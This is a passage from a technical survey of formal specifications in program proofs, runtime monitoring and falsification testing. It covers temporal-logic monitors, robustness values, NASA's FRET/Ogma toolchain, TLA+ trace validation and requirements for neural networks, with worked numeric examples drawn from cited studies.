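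Most of this is specific to one algorithm. A routine that found the root by repeatedly halving an interval would have no z, and neither would a neural network trained to estimate roots. The requirement on the result would apply unchanged to both.

Proofs also need frame conditions, which list what a function or loop may change. When one function calls another, the prover normally uses only the called function's contract. If the contract doesn't rule out a change to some variable, the prover has to allow for any new value. Petiot and colleagues give the example of a loop that searches an array without changing it. If the loop's frame condition wrongly allows changes to the array, the program still works and passes its tests, but the proof fails because the prover has to allow for the loop having changed the contents.

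A proof may also need a stronger condition than the one people care about. Suppose x and y both start at 1, and each step adds y to x and then adds 1 to y. The condition x ≥ 1 always holds, but it isn't inductive. The state x = 1, y = −5 satisfies it, and the next step makes x equal to −4. The program never reaches that state, but x ≥ 1 alone doesn't exclude it. Adding the condition y ≥ 0 makes the proof work. A tester who cares only about x can ignore y ≥ 0. A monitor might still check it, since a fault that made y negative would show up there before x fell below 1.

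### When a proof fails

A loose contract can be easy to prove and still accept wrong results. In an example from Becker and colleagues, the routine set_x(n) sets the variable x to n + 1, but its contract requires only that x > n. The proof succeeds, yet the same contract, used as a test oracle for set_x(2), would accept x = 1,000,000.

Testing the correct routine doesn't expose this weakness, but proving something about a program that calls it does. Suppose the main program calls set_x(2) and then asserts that x = 3. The prover can establish only that x > 2, so it can't prove the assertion and returns x = 4 as a counterexample. An engineer who sees the failed proof may look for a bug that doesn't exist.

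Petiot and colleagues distinguish three causes of a failed proof. The code may conflict with its specification, the contract of a called function or loop may be too weak, or the prover may simply be unable to find a proof that exists. Their tool, StaDy, tells these apart by running the specification:

1. It turns the annotations into run-time checks and generates test inputs that try to make one fail. If one does, the code and the specification conflict.
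2. If none fails, it replaces called functions and loops by code that returns any values their contracts allow. If a check now fails on an input that the original program handled correctly, a contract is too weak.
3. If both searches covered every path through the program and found nothing, the tool blames the prover. If they were incomplete, it gives no diagnosis.

StaDy first replaces one function or loop at a time with its contract, which can show exactly which contract is too weak. Sometimes it must replace several together. Suppose a program must add at least 4 to x, and it calls three functions that each add 2 but whose contracts only require each to add at least 1. With one function replaced, the total is still at least 5. With all three replaced, the total can be 3, which is less than the program requires.

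To test StaDy, Petiot and colleagues took 20 verified C programs of 35 to 100 lines and made 928 altered versions, each with one small change to the code or the specification. The prover still verified 80 of them. StaDy's first step found a conflict between code and specification in 776 of the other 848. Its second step produced a counterexample for 48 of the remaining 72, so StaDy explained 97.2% of the failed proofs. It took 2.7 seconds on average, compared with 13.0 seconds for a failed proof attempt.

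This is a strong result for small programs with planted errors. But most of those errors caused plain conflicts between code and specification, and the experiment did not properly cover proofs that fail because of the prover. Petiot and colleagues also hadn't yet tested whether the diagnoses help engineers.

Becker and colleagues take test inputs from the prover's counterexample instead of searching for them separately. Their tool runs the program twice on these inputs, first normally and then in what they call a giant-step run. The giant-step run takes the results of called functions and loops from the counterexample instead of executing them. For set_x(2), the normal run gives x = 3 and the assertion holds. The giant-step run takes x = 4 from the counterexample, which satisfies the contract but violates the assertion, so the contract is too weak.

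The same method can find a missing loop invariant. If an engineer deletes the invariant n < (r + 1)² from the square root routine, the proof fails with the counterexample n = 1. The normal run correctly returns 1. In the giant-step run, the loop ends with r = 0, y = 0 and z = 1. These values satisfy the three remaining invariants, but 0 is not the square root of 1. If the counterexample's values had violated an invariant, the tool would have discarded it as invalid.

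The tool correctly classified all 16 altered programs that Becker and colleagues could carry over from Petiot's work. It was much less successful on a set of 24 SPARK programs with 247 checks. It identified 57 conflicts between code and specification and 14 invalid counterexamples, narrowed 22 cases to either a conflict or a weak contract, and could not classify the other 154. One common obstacle was assertions with quantifiers, which the tool often couldn't evaluate at run time.

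Petiot and colleagues hoped that better diagnosis would remove a major obstacle to using program proofs in industry. Ten years later, after interviewing 30 practitioners, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) report in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* that such proofs are still not mainstream.

### Verdicts that developers can use

A proof can take hours and refer to anything in the model. A verdict on a running program should take little computation, depend only on what the monitor can observe, and give developers some idea of the cause. *How Good Are the Specs?* (Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues, 2016) examined how well existing specifications of Java's standard library work in practice.

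Legunsen and colleagues monitored 199 specifications in 200 open-source projects, using 18,065 tests written by people and about 2.1 million generated automatically. Other researchers had written 182 of the specifications by formalising sentences with words like "must" and "should" in Java's documentation. The other 17 were "mined", meaning a program had derived them from recorded executions.

The slowdown from monitoring was a lesser problem. With all 182 written specifications monitored, the projects' own tests took about 4.3 times as long on average, or 12.5 extra seconds. Legunsen and colleagues consider this acceptable during development but not in operation. Some time-sensitive tests failed only because the monitor slowed them down, and the study excluded projects where this happened.

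The verdicts themselves were much less satisfactory. The table counts repeated violations of one specification at the same line of code only once.

| | Written specifications | Mined specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications monitored | 182 | 17 |
| Violations reported | 5,263 | 1,141 |
| Violations inspected | 652 | 200 |
| Judged to be real bugs | 110 | 4 |
| False alarms | 530 | 186 |
| Too hard to judge | 12 | 10 |
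| Share of false alarms among those judged | 82.81% | 97.89% |
| Specifications that led to a bug | 11 | 3 |

The 114 violations judged to be real came from 97 bugs, two of which the developers had already fixed. Legunsen and colleagues reported the other 95 with proposed fixes. By publication, developers had accepted 74 and rejected three.

Some of the accepted corrections may not have fixed serious bugs. Forty-nine were for a single rule, which requires a program to flush a stream (push any waiting data through it) before reading the result. One developer doubted that such a correction was necessary but accepted it because it would do no harm. The true share of false alarms may also have been higher for the written specifications, because Legunsen and colleagues left out 21 of these specifications that they considered uninformative, including two faulty ones that every call to certain methods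 violated.

Many of the specifications looked correct. The best known concerns iterators, objects that return a collection's elements one at a time. It requires a program to call hasNext() and get "true" before every call to next(), which fails if no element is left. Researchers often use this rule as their standard example. In the study, it found four bugs and raised 150 false alarms.

A typical false alarm came from a program that checked that a list was not empty and then took its first element without calling hasNext(). This is safe because an element remains, but the rule allows only hasNext() as the check. Someone who wants to prove a program safe can satisfy the rule by adding the missing call. When a monitor applies the rule to code that other people wrote, it raises a false alarm for every other safe way of ensuring that an element remains.

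Another rule forbids changing a map, a table of keys and values, while a program is going through its entries. In Java, adding a key then causes an error, but replacing the value of an existing key is allowed. All nine violations that the researchers inspected were harmless. When the researchers asked why anyone would use this rule, the monitoring tool's developers answered that simple rules are easy to write and users can filter out the false alarms themselves.

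Other specifications detected real but harmless mistakes. Two of them reported programs that closed a stream when closing it had no effect, producing 113 violations, about a fifth of all false alarms from written specifications.

A monitor can report a false violation when it can't observe a relevant event. In one project checked against the flush rule, the program did flush its stream, but it called the method through a more general type that the specification didn't cover. The monitor evaluated the rule correctly on the events it received, but the flush wasn't among them, so it reported the call as missing.

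These specifications came from documentation rather than from proofs, so the percentages don't directly predict how a proof's specification would perform. But the main cause can affect both kinds of specification. A condition that is sufficient but not necessary for safety works well in a proof but raises false alarms in a monitor, as the car's condition does when the controller's next turn comes early.

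Even a correct alarm may not show developers what to repair. The monitor reported the line of code and linked to an explanation, yet each reviewer still needed 4 to 54 minutes per violation. Inspecting the violations and preparing corrections took about 1,200 hours in total.

A failed contract check doesn't identify the cause of the failure either. In *A Survey on Nonconformance Classification by Java/JML Developers*, 15 developers examined failed run-time checks. In one case, the routine distPointLine passed a negative number to a division routine whose precondition did not allow it. Some developers blamed distPointLine's code for not scaling its numbers first. Others thought distPointLine's precondition was too weak, and others, like the researchers, thought the division routine's precondition was too strict. Some could not identify a cause.

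## How does a temporal requirement judge a single finite run?

A contract applies to one call at a time. Many requirements, such as "the car never reaches the wall" or "every request gets an answer", concern the order and timing of events over a whole run. Engineers usually write these in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually".

### Two temporal logics

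Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a run as an infinite sequence of states, with basic statements that are true or false in each state. Signal temporal logic (STL) describes quantities that vary over time, such as position or speed. Its basic statements compare numbers, and its operators can have time limits.

| Operator | LTL | STL | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| next | ○φ | X φ (sampled signals only) | φ holds in the next state |
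| always | □φ | G[a,b] φ | φ holds at every moment from now on (STL: every moment from a to b time units from now) |
| eventually | ◇φ | F[a,b] φ | φ holds at some such moment |
| until | φ U ψ | φ U[a,b] ψ | ψ holds at some such moment, and φ holds at every moment before it |

In LTL, the car's requirement is □(p > 0). In STL, G[0,20](p > 0) limits it to the next 20 seconds.

A monitor observes only a finite beginning of a run, and LTL's standard definition gives such a beginning no truth value. Treating it as a complete run would be misleading. For example, "the car eventually parks" would be false after one second just because the car hadn't parked yet.

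Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore keep the infinite runs and consider every way the observed beginning could continue. The verdict is:

- satisfied, if every possible continuation satisfies the formula
- violated, if no possible continuation satisfies it
- not yet decided, in all other cases

The temporal requirement ¬p U init, for example, means that a program must not do p until it has called a function named init. If p happens first, the verdict is "violated", whatever the program does afterwards. If init comes first, the verdict is "satisfied" and the monitor can stop. Until either happens, the verdict is "not yet decided".

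Bauer and colleagues translate each formula into a state machine that reads one state at a time and returns a verdict as early as possible. For a standard collection of specification patterns, almost all of these machines had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined.

Another method, formula progression, rewrites the formula after each state. For ¬p U init, a state with init turns the formula into "true", a state with p but not init turns it into "false", and a state with neither leaves it unchanged. A monitor can't just work out a verdict for each part of a formula and combine them. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, give the example ◇a ∨ ◇¬a, meaning that a is eventually true or eventually false. Every run satisfies this, so the verdict is "satisfied" before the first state arrives, even though both halves are undecided. They proved that progression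 finds every verdict that exists, provided the monitor can recognise when a rewritten formula is always true or always false.

### Requirements that no monitor can decide

The form of a requirement determines which verdicts are possible:

- □(p > 0) is a safety property, which means that every violation shows up at some definite moment. A monitor can return "violated" but never "satisfied", because the car could still reach the wall later.
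- ◇(p < 2), meaning that the car eventually comes within 2 m of the wall, is a liveness property. No finite beginning can rule it out, so a monitor can return "satisfied" but never "violated".
- □(r → ◇a), meaning that an acknowledgement eventually follows every request, allows neither verdict. Whatever has happened so far, the run could continue with acknowledgements forever, which satisfies the formula, or with requests and no acknowledgements, which violates it.

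A property is monitorable if watching a run can lead to a verdict, but researchers disagree about how often this must be possible. Under the weakest definition that Amjad and colleagues discuss, one finite beginning that yields a verdict is enough. Bauer and colleagues require that a verdict remain possible after every finite beginning. The property "a happens infinitely often, or b holds in the second state" is monitorable only under the weaker definition. If b holds in the second state, the monitor can report success immediately, but if it doesn't, no later observation can lead to a verdict.

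A deadline solves the problem for requests. If each request must be acknowledged within five seconds, the monitor can report a violation as soon as five seconds pass without an acknowledgement. This requirement is stronger than the original, so somebody has to decide that five seconds is the right limit.

When a requirement has no deadline, a monitor can only guess whether a run will satisfy it. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) identifies frequent undecided verdicts as the main disadvantage of the three-valued approach, and proposes predicting the verdict from earlier events in the same run. An older proposal gives a provisional verdict by treating the run as if it had just ended. Amjad and colleagues show how arbitrary this can be with a flashing light that is required to be on infinitely often. The provisional verdict is "true" if the observation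 happens to stop while the light is on, and "false" if it stops a moment later.

### Measuring the margin

For numerical signals, a monitor can return a robustness value instead of a bare verdict. A positive value means that the run satisfies the formula, a negative value means that it violates it, and the size is the margin. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, describe a software library that computes these values for robots and other physical systems. The rules build up the value of a formula from its parts:

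- p > c has the value p − c, and p < c has the value c − p.
- "Not φ" has the value of φ with its sign reversed.
- "φ and ψ" has the smaller of the two values, and "φ or ψ" the larger.
- "Always φ" has the smallest value that φ takes in the time interval, and "eventually φ" the largest.
- For "φ until ψ", take each moment at which ψ might end the wait. Find the smaller of ψ's value at that moment and φ's lowest value up to then. The result is the largest of these numbers.

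Suppose a car must stay clear of the wall for two seconds but also come within 2 m of it at some point, as it might when parking. The formula is G[0,2](p > 0) ∧ F[0,2](p < 2), and a sensor records five positions:

| Time (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position p (m) | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Value of p > 0 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Value of p < 2 | −8 | −4 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

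The value of the "always" part is the smallest number in its row, 1.2, and the value of the "eventually" part is the largest in its row, 0.8. Since the formula requires both parts, its robustness value is the smaller of the two, 0.8 m. The car satisfied the requirement, and measurement errors of less than 0.8 m could not change that verdict.

A positive robustness value can also be uninformative. In an example from Yamaguchi and colleagues, a grant signal must reach 3 within five time units whenever a request signal reaches 3. In one run the request signal never rises above 2, so the robustness value is +1 even though the run never tests the response. An extension of STL that separates inputs from outputs gives this run an "output robustness" of infinity, which means the result doesn't depend on the outputs.

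STL cannot express some useful requirements, such as that a signal settle after a disturbance at a level not known in advance. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) extends robustness values to a richer logic that can. In the paper's example, the signal must start to settle within 10 time units and then stay within 0.5 of some level for 8 units. In the best 8-unit stretch of one run, the signal ranges from 1.75 to 3.0. The best level is the midpoint, 2.375, and the signal strays up to 0.625 from it, so the robustness value is 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125.

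### Violations between measurements

The calculation for the parking car uses only five measured positions. Suppose a simulator records the position every 0.5 seconds, but the controller can change the velocity every 0.25 seconds. The car starts 1 m from the wall, moves towards it at 6 m/s for 0.25 seconds, then moves away at the same speed for another 0.25 seconds. After the first 0.25 seconds, it is 0.5 m beyond the wall, which a simulator may allow. Both recorded positions are 1 m, so the computed robustness is +1, while the true value is −0.5.

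Filling in the gap doesn't necessarily help. RTAMT can treat time as continuous, but it then assumes each measured value stays constant until the next one. Drawing a straight line between the two measurements would also give 1 m throughout. Chalupa and colleagues let the user choose how to fill in the gap, because their logic defines a robustness value only once the values between samples are specified.

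If the car's speed is limited to 6 m/s, it can travel at most 3 m between two measurements, enough to go 1.5 m towards the wall and 1.5 m back. So if the robustness value computed from the samples is above 1.5 m, the car can't have reached the wall between measurements.

### Searching for a violation

Falsification uses the robustness value to choose tests. A program simulates the system with some input, computes the value and looks for another input that lowers it. A negative value means the run violates the requirement. If the search finds no violation, one may still exist.

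*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. Each input sets the throttle position at seven moments and the brake pressure at three, and the simulator interpolates between them. With full throttle at the first three moments, none afterwards and no braking, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds, so the value is about +0.4. Keeping the throttle fully open raises the peak to 120.2, which violates the requirement and gives a value of about −0.2.

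The search is difficult because the rules consist of minimums and maximums. In the parking example, the value of G[0,2](p > 0) depends only on the position at 1.5 seconds. Small changes to the other positions have no effect until one of them becomes the new minimum, and then the slope changes abruptly. Methods that follow a smooth slope downhill therefore work poorly, and most tools use searches that need no derivatives. Requirements about gears are even harder because a gear is a whole number, so the robustness value can stay at 0.5 over a wide range of inputs, without indicating which changes would lower it.

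When a requirement combines quantities in different units, its value can hide progress toward a violation. One requirement for the same car is that if the engine stays at or below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed must stay at or below 35 for the first 4 seconds. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so the requirement's value is the larger of the two parts' values. If the engine peaks at 3,400 revolutions per minute, the first part's value is 400. Raising the top speed from 30 to 34 brings the car closer to breaking the speed limit, but the requirement's value stays at 400. Chalupa and colleagues suggest scaling each quantity by its normal operating range.

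Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built LLM-Falsifier, which uses a language model to choose the inputs. The tool gives the model the formula, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the results of recent simulations, including the moment that determined the robustness value. They tested it with gpt-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI, on 21 specifications from a 2025 competition for falsification tools. LLM-Falsifier ranked first or joint first on 14, and on six of those its first simulation found a violation in every run.

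Its results were much less consistent on the four specifications for systems with neural network controllers. The table gives the number of successful runs out of ten and, in brackets, the average number of simulations those runs needed.

| Specification | Best competition tool | LLM-Falsifier | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural controller, NN | 10 (2.0) | 1 (97.0) | 10 (38.6) |
| Neural controller, NNβ | 10 (30.9) | 0 | 0 |
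| Neural controller, NNx | 10 (192.3) | 10 (1.0) | 0 |
| Steam condenser, SC | 10 (45.1) | 0 | 0 |

FReaK, which builds a simplified model of the system and calculates which inputs look most dangerous, was the best competition tool in all four cases. LLM-Falsifier had a limit of 100 simulations per run, compared with 1,500 for the other tools. The lower limit can't fully explain its result on NN, where random inputs needed fewer than 40 simulations on average.

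The language model's advantage seems to come from the meaning of the names. With only numbered inputs and robustness values, a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, needed 25.2 simulations on average to break the speed limit and failed in one run out of ten. When the prompt also included the formula and names such as "throttle" and "speed", it succeeded every time, after 1.4 simulations on average. A person would also guess from these names that full throttle makes a car go fast. The method is most useful when each simulation takes a long time, since gpt-5-mini took about 82 seconds per attempt on the car model.

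Testers can also use falsification to look for behaviour that a manufacturer has hidden. In the diesel emissions scandal, illegal software detected the official driving test and switched off emission cleaning in other conditions. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) formalise a rule that compares two runs rather than judging one: a drive close to the official test must produce emissions close to those in the test. They search for drives that break this rule, and apply a similar comparison to a hypothetical system that scores university applicants. In that system, a runtime monitor searches for applicants whose scores differ too much given how similar they are.

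### From an English requirement to a monitor

A monitor can't observe the future, so it must wait to judge a formula with a deadline. RTAMT rewrites such formulas to refer to the past. For example, "if there is a request now, a grant follows within five time units" becomes "if there was a request five units ago, there has been a grant since". The rewritten formula expresses the same requirement, but its verdict comes five units later.

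NASA uses past-time formulas in a chain of three tools. FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, translates restricted English into temporal logic. Ogma turns the formula into a program in Copilot, a language for monitors, and Copilot's compiler produces C code. *Automated Translation of Natural Language Requirements to Runtime Monitors*, by Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, traces a requirement intended to stop an aircraft from stalling. If the airspeed falls below 100 m/s in flight, the autopilot must bring it back to at least 100 m/s within 10 seconds.

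1. The engineer enters the requirement in FRET's restricted English, which has separate fields for the scope ("in flight mode"), condition ("if airspeed < 100"), component ("the aircraft"), timing ("within 10 seconds") and response ("satisfy (airspeed >= 100)").
2. FRET produces a past-time formula several lines long. Its core is that if the airspeed had just dropped below 100 ten seconds ago, it must have been at least 100 at some point since. The rest handles the beginning and end of flight mode.
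3. The engineer gives the type of each variable and defines "flight" as altitude > 0. Ogma then writes the Copilot program and links the formula to a function that runs when the aircraft violates the requirement.
4. Copilot generates C code without loops or dynamic memory allocation, so its running time is predictable. The aircraft's software copies in the latest sensor values and calls the monitor at each step. Engineers write the response to a violation themselves, which could be a log entry or a switch to a fallback.

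Perez and colleagues tested the monitor in a flight simulator by making an aircraft stall. The monitor reported a violation after the aircraft had spent 10 seconds below the limit. It kept reporting the violation after the aircraft recovered, because the formula requires the rule to have held at every moment so far.

The formal version is also weaker than the English may suggest. The 10 seconds start when the airspeed drops below 100 m/s, and reaching 100 even momentarily satisfies the response. An aircraft could stay at 95 m/s for nine seconds, reach 100, drop back to 95 and repeat this for the whole flight without violating the requirement. FRET provides diagrams and a simulator to help engineers notice such details.

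The same requirement can also be used for proof. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) describes how FRET exports requirements both as Copilot monitors and as contracts for the model checker Kind 2, although it cannot automatically export them to theorem-proving tools such as Event-B. Perez and colleagues took requirements that engineers had already model-checked on industrial test problems from Lockheed Martin, attached the generated monitors to code for two of these problems, and tested it on random inputs from QuickCheck. The monitors found violations consistent with the model-checking results, sometimes within seconds where the model checkers had run out of time. These results are good evidence that one requirement can serve both purposes, although Perez and colleagues call them preliminary.

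The generated monitor still has to receive the right data. Dutle, Titolo and colleagues (2020), in *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight*, planned to use the tools in NASA's software for autonomous drones, with requirements such as staying 250 feet horizontally or 50 feet vertically from other aircraft. Variable names in FRET are arbitrary, they note, so engineers must match each one to a real signal in the drone. According to NASA's *Ogma* documentation, if the tool can't find a matching signal when it generates monitors for robots, it continues without a warning, and the monitor never receives that variable's values. Ogma can also call a language model to translate requirements, but NASA doesn't guarantee the translation and tells users to check it.

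Timing and reporting also need care. *Monitoring ROS2* (Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) describes how to generate monitors for ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots. Its example limits how long a drone's motor may draw a high current in strong wind. FRET counts the duration in time steps, but the generated monitor runs whenever new input arrives, so engineers have to make sure that ten steps take ten seconds. The monitor sends an empty message for each violation and nothing otherwise, so silence can mean either that the drone is satisfying its requirements or that the monitor has crashed.

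### Checking recorded runs against a TLA+ specification

A specification for model checking can describe a whole design rather than a single requirement. A specification in TLA+, a language popular for distributed systems, defines the allowed starting states and the allowed steps from each state. The TLA+ model checker, TLC, checks properties of the design, but not whether the real program follows it.

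*Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (2024) describes a way to compare a program's run with its specification. Engineers make the program record its events or variable values, then write a small extension that restricts the specification to steps matching the recording. The TLC model checker searches for an allowed run that matches the recording. If none exists, the program and the specification disagree. Suppose the specification requires a server to go from "follower" to "candidate" before it becomes "leader", but the recording goes straight from "follower" to "leader". The server may have broken the rule, or the program may have made both changes before it recorded anything.

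The recording doesn't have to include every variable, because TLC can try the possible values of the missing ones. But this can create too many possible runs to search. A match shows only that one recorded run fits the design, even if engineers have verified the design extensively.

*Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) reports on applying this method to CCF, Microsoft's open-source platform for services that several organisations share without having to trust one another. CCF's servers must agree on the order of entries in a shared log and on which entries are final, or "committed". Engineers had reverse-engineered a TLA+ specification of this protocol from the existing code, so when a recording didn't fit the specification, the mistake could be in the specification, the code or both. Much of the effort went into working out where the mistake was and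 into matching the abstract steps of the specification to the detailed steps of the program.

The comparison revealed a serious safety bug, in which servers could move the commit point forward after a message rejecting new entries. Because of this bug, the team decided to invest more in the method, and they changed the specification substantially to match the code. They later checked a second specification, which covers what clients of the service can observe, with much less effort. This second check required no added recording code in CCF, because they collected the observations through its ordinary web interface and reconstructed the transactions from their identifiers.

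## How can a formal requirement be stated for a neural network?

Temporal operators combine basic statements such as p > 0, which somebody must first define. This is usually the obstacle for a network that reads camera images. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) gives the example of a requirement for a self-driving car, "Always detect pedestrians". As a contract, this would require the network to report a pedestrian whenever the image shows one. The postcondition, that the network reports a pedestrian, is easy to check, but the precondition, that the image shows one, would have to be a formula over the brightness of perhaps a million pixels, and nobody knows how to write it. Bollig described the same problem with pictures of dogs and cats. Because of this problem, such networks lack the kind of functional contract that the sorting routine had.

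Requirements for neural networks therefore take other forms. Some apply only when the inputs have a physical meaning, some compare a network's outputs with one another, and others rely on human labels or a second network to define "pedestrian".

### Input regions and output regions

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its neural network takes five measurements of the aircraft and an intruder (the distance between them, two angles and two speeds) and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), ACAS Xu is the oldest benchmark in the field, and its properties came from the engineers who designed the software.

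Each property has the form

for all x: P(x) → Q(f(x))

where f is the function that the network computes, P describes a region of inputs and Q a region of outputs. This is an ordinary contract, with P as the precondition and Q as the postcondition. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, write out the first property in physical units:

distance ≥ 55,947.691 ft ∧ own speed ≥ 1,145 ft/s ∧ intruder speed ≤ 60 ft/s → score of "clear of conflict" < 1,500

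When the intruder is about 17 km away and much slower, the score for doing nothing must stay low. A verifier searches the whole region for an input that satisfies the input condition P but violates the output condition Q. A test oracle or a monitor can use the same property without translation, since checking one decision takes four comparisons.

These properties are precise but weak. The first limits the score of one advisory but doesn't determine which advisory the network chooses. If "clear of conflict" scores 1,400 and "strong left" scores 1,000, the network satisfies the property and the aircraft still turns. Property 3 covers an intruder directly ahead and approaching, and it forbids only "clear of conflict". A network that turned the aircraft into the intruder's path would satisfy it. So would one that alternated between left and right until the aircraft collided, because the property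 applies to each decision separately. The properties also allow any output for inputs outside the regions the engineers chose.

### Local robustness

Nobody can describe a useful region of images by giving limits for each pixel, but it is easy to describe a small region around one particular image. Local robustness does this. Cordeiro and colleagues define a network f as robust around an input x̂ if

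for all x: ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε → ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

Here ε is the largest permitted change to the input and δ the largest permitted change to the output. For a classifier, the conclusion is usually that the chosen class stays the same. Suppose x̂ is a street photograph, brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the distance between two images is the largest difference in any pixel. With ε = 0.01, the formula covers every image made by lightening or darkening each pixel by up to 0.01.

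The formula compares the network's output for neighbouring images with its output for x̂, so a network that labels a pedestrian as a lamp post can still be robust around that photograph. Specifications often avoid this by requiring the network to give x̂ and its neighbours the label that a person has judged correct for x̂.

A more serious problem is that the specification covers only images very close to the reference image. A photograph of the same street one second later will usually differ from the first by much more than 0.01 in many pixels. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) points out that the regions around reference images may contain no images from the test set. It studies an alternative that defines a region by which of the network's neurons are active instead of by distance in pixels, so the region can include images that look quite different. But the specification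 then refers to neurons inside one trained network, and retraining can change what those neurons respond to.

Ideally, a specification would cover exactly the inputs that the network will receive in operation, which researchers call the data manifold. Cordeiro and colleagues note that this manifold usually has no precise mathematical definition. The most common substitute is a collection of small regions around the training inputs, which may number in the hundreds of millions.

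Local robustness is also awkward to monitor, because classifying one new image doesn't show how the network would classify the neighbouring ones.

### Relations between several runs

A requirement can also relate two runs of a network without specifying the correct output of either. The search for hidden diesel emissions used a rule of this kind.

| Requirement | Formula, for all x and x′ | Example |
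|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | if x′ exceeds x in one feature and equals it in the others, f(x) ≤ f(x′) | A higher income never lowers a credit score |
| Fairness | if x and x′ differ only in a protected feature, f(x) = f(x′) | Changing an applicant's sex never changes the decision |
| Metamorphic relation | if x′ = T(x), f(x′) = S(f(x)) | Mirroring the image of a road reverses the steering angle |
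| Global robustness | if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ δ | No small change to any input changes the output much |

In a metamorphic relation, T is a chosen change to the input and S is the change that should follow in the output. All four requirements are 2-safety properties, so two finite runs are enough to show a violation. More generally, a violation of a k-safety property takes at most k runs to show.

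Such a relation is useful for testing Bollig's second small network, which has weights like those produced by training. If its task is to return the larger of two numbers, swapping the inputs should not change the output. The network returns 92.79 for 4 and 93, which looks like a small error, but with the published weights it returns 96.55 for 93 and 4. The two answers differ by 3.76, so at least one must be wrong by 1.88 or more. A tester can work this out without knowing that the right answer is 93.

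However, a network that always returned 0 would pass this check and satisfy all four examples in the table. If people's postcodes are closely related to their ethnicity, a network can also satisfy the fairness formula while discriminating through the postcode, because x and x′ must have the same postcode.

Global robustness can be too strict, because any classifier that uses more than one class has a boundary between classes, and two almost identical inputs on opposite sides of it get different labels. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a newer version, confidence-based robustness, which allows such label changes only near the boundary.

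To check these relations in operation, a monitor has to run the network again on a changed input. This is easy for fairness if the protected feature has two values. For monotonicity there may be infinitely many inputs to compare, and the monitor can try only a few.

### Deriving a network's duty from the whole system

Some requirements are worth stating because a safety argument depends on them. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, give the example of a car driving in a crosswind on a straight road 6 m wide. A sensor measures the car's distance from the middle of the road to within 0.25 m. The wind pushes the car sideways by a distance that changes by at most 1 m from one time step to the next. At each step, a neural network receives the current reading a and the previous reading b and chooses a change u in the car's sideways velocity. The system requirement is that the car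 never leaves the road.

The network alone can't satisfy this requirement, because the result also depends on the wind, the sensor and the car. The duty that Daggitt and colleagues assign to the network is

|a| ≤ 3.25 ∧ |b| ≤ 3.25 → |u + 2a − b| < 1.25

The numbers follow from the road's width. In the last step the car moved by about a − b. Another such move would take it to 2a − b, and the network's correction u changes this to u + 2a − b, which must be less than 1.25 m from the middle. Errors in the two readings can distort the estimate by up to 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75 m, and a change in the wind can add another 1 m. So the car ends up less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 m from the middle, which is still on the road. If a = 2 and b = 1, for example, the car is heading for 3 m, and the network must choose a u between −4.25 and −1.75.

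This property again consists of an input region and an output region, but here the engineers prove in Agda, an interactive theorem prover, that any controller with the property keeps the car on the road. A network verifier then only has to establish that the trained network has the property.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a monitor that enforced it would sometimes reject a harmless decision. It also depends on the limits for the wind and the sensor. If the wind's push changes by 2 m in one step, the car can leave the road even when the network meets the condition. Prebet and colleagues similarly derive their network's requirement from a proof about continuous motion.

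### The embedding gap

The car's network doesn't take metres as input. Like most networks, it works better with inputs between 0 and 1, so the software first converts each reading with the formula (reading + 4)/8. A reading of −3.25 m becomes 0.09375 and a reading of 3.25 m becomes 0.90625. If a′ and b′ are the converted readings, the output condition becomes

2.75 < u + 16a′ − 8b′ < 5.25

A road engineer could check the original condition but would hardly recognise the converted version. If the conversion contains a mistake, the verifier may correctly prove a property unrelated to the road. Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a link between the two statements the embedding gap.

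Their tool, Vehicle, lets an engineer write the requirement once, in metres, together with the conversion formula. It then generates three versions:

- Queries for the network verifier Marabou. There are two for the car, one for each way of breaking the output condition. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back to metres.
- A loss function for training, which penalises the network for violating the requirement.
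- A statement in Agda, which the proof about the whole car can use.

Daggitt and colleagues proved that the training and verification versions express the same property. Training with the loss function doesn't guarantee that the network satisfies the requirement, so the network must still be verified. Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the network file. If somebody retrains the network, the fingerprint no longer matches and the Agda proof fails until the verifier checks the new file.

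Some quantities are harder to convert. Cordeiro and colleagues consider a yes/no input that the software encodes as 0 or 1. Requiring the input to be exactly 0 or 1 splits the verification into two cases, and the number of cases grows quickly with more such inputs. Engineers usually allow any value from 0 to 1 instead. The verifier may then report a counterexample at 0.97, which doesn't correspond to any real situation.

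Vehicle can't verify more than Marabou can. It accepts only linear conditions and rejects requirements that mix "for every" with "there exists". Somebody must also supply the requirement, and Vehicle's developers acknowledge that this makes the tool hard to apply to vision and language.

### VNN-LIB 2.0 and the model file

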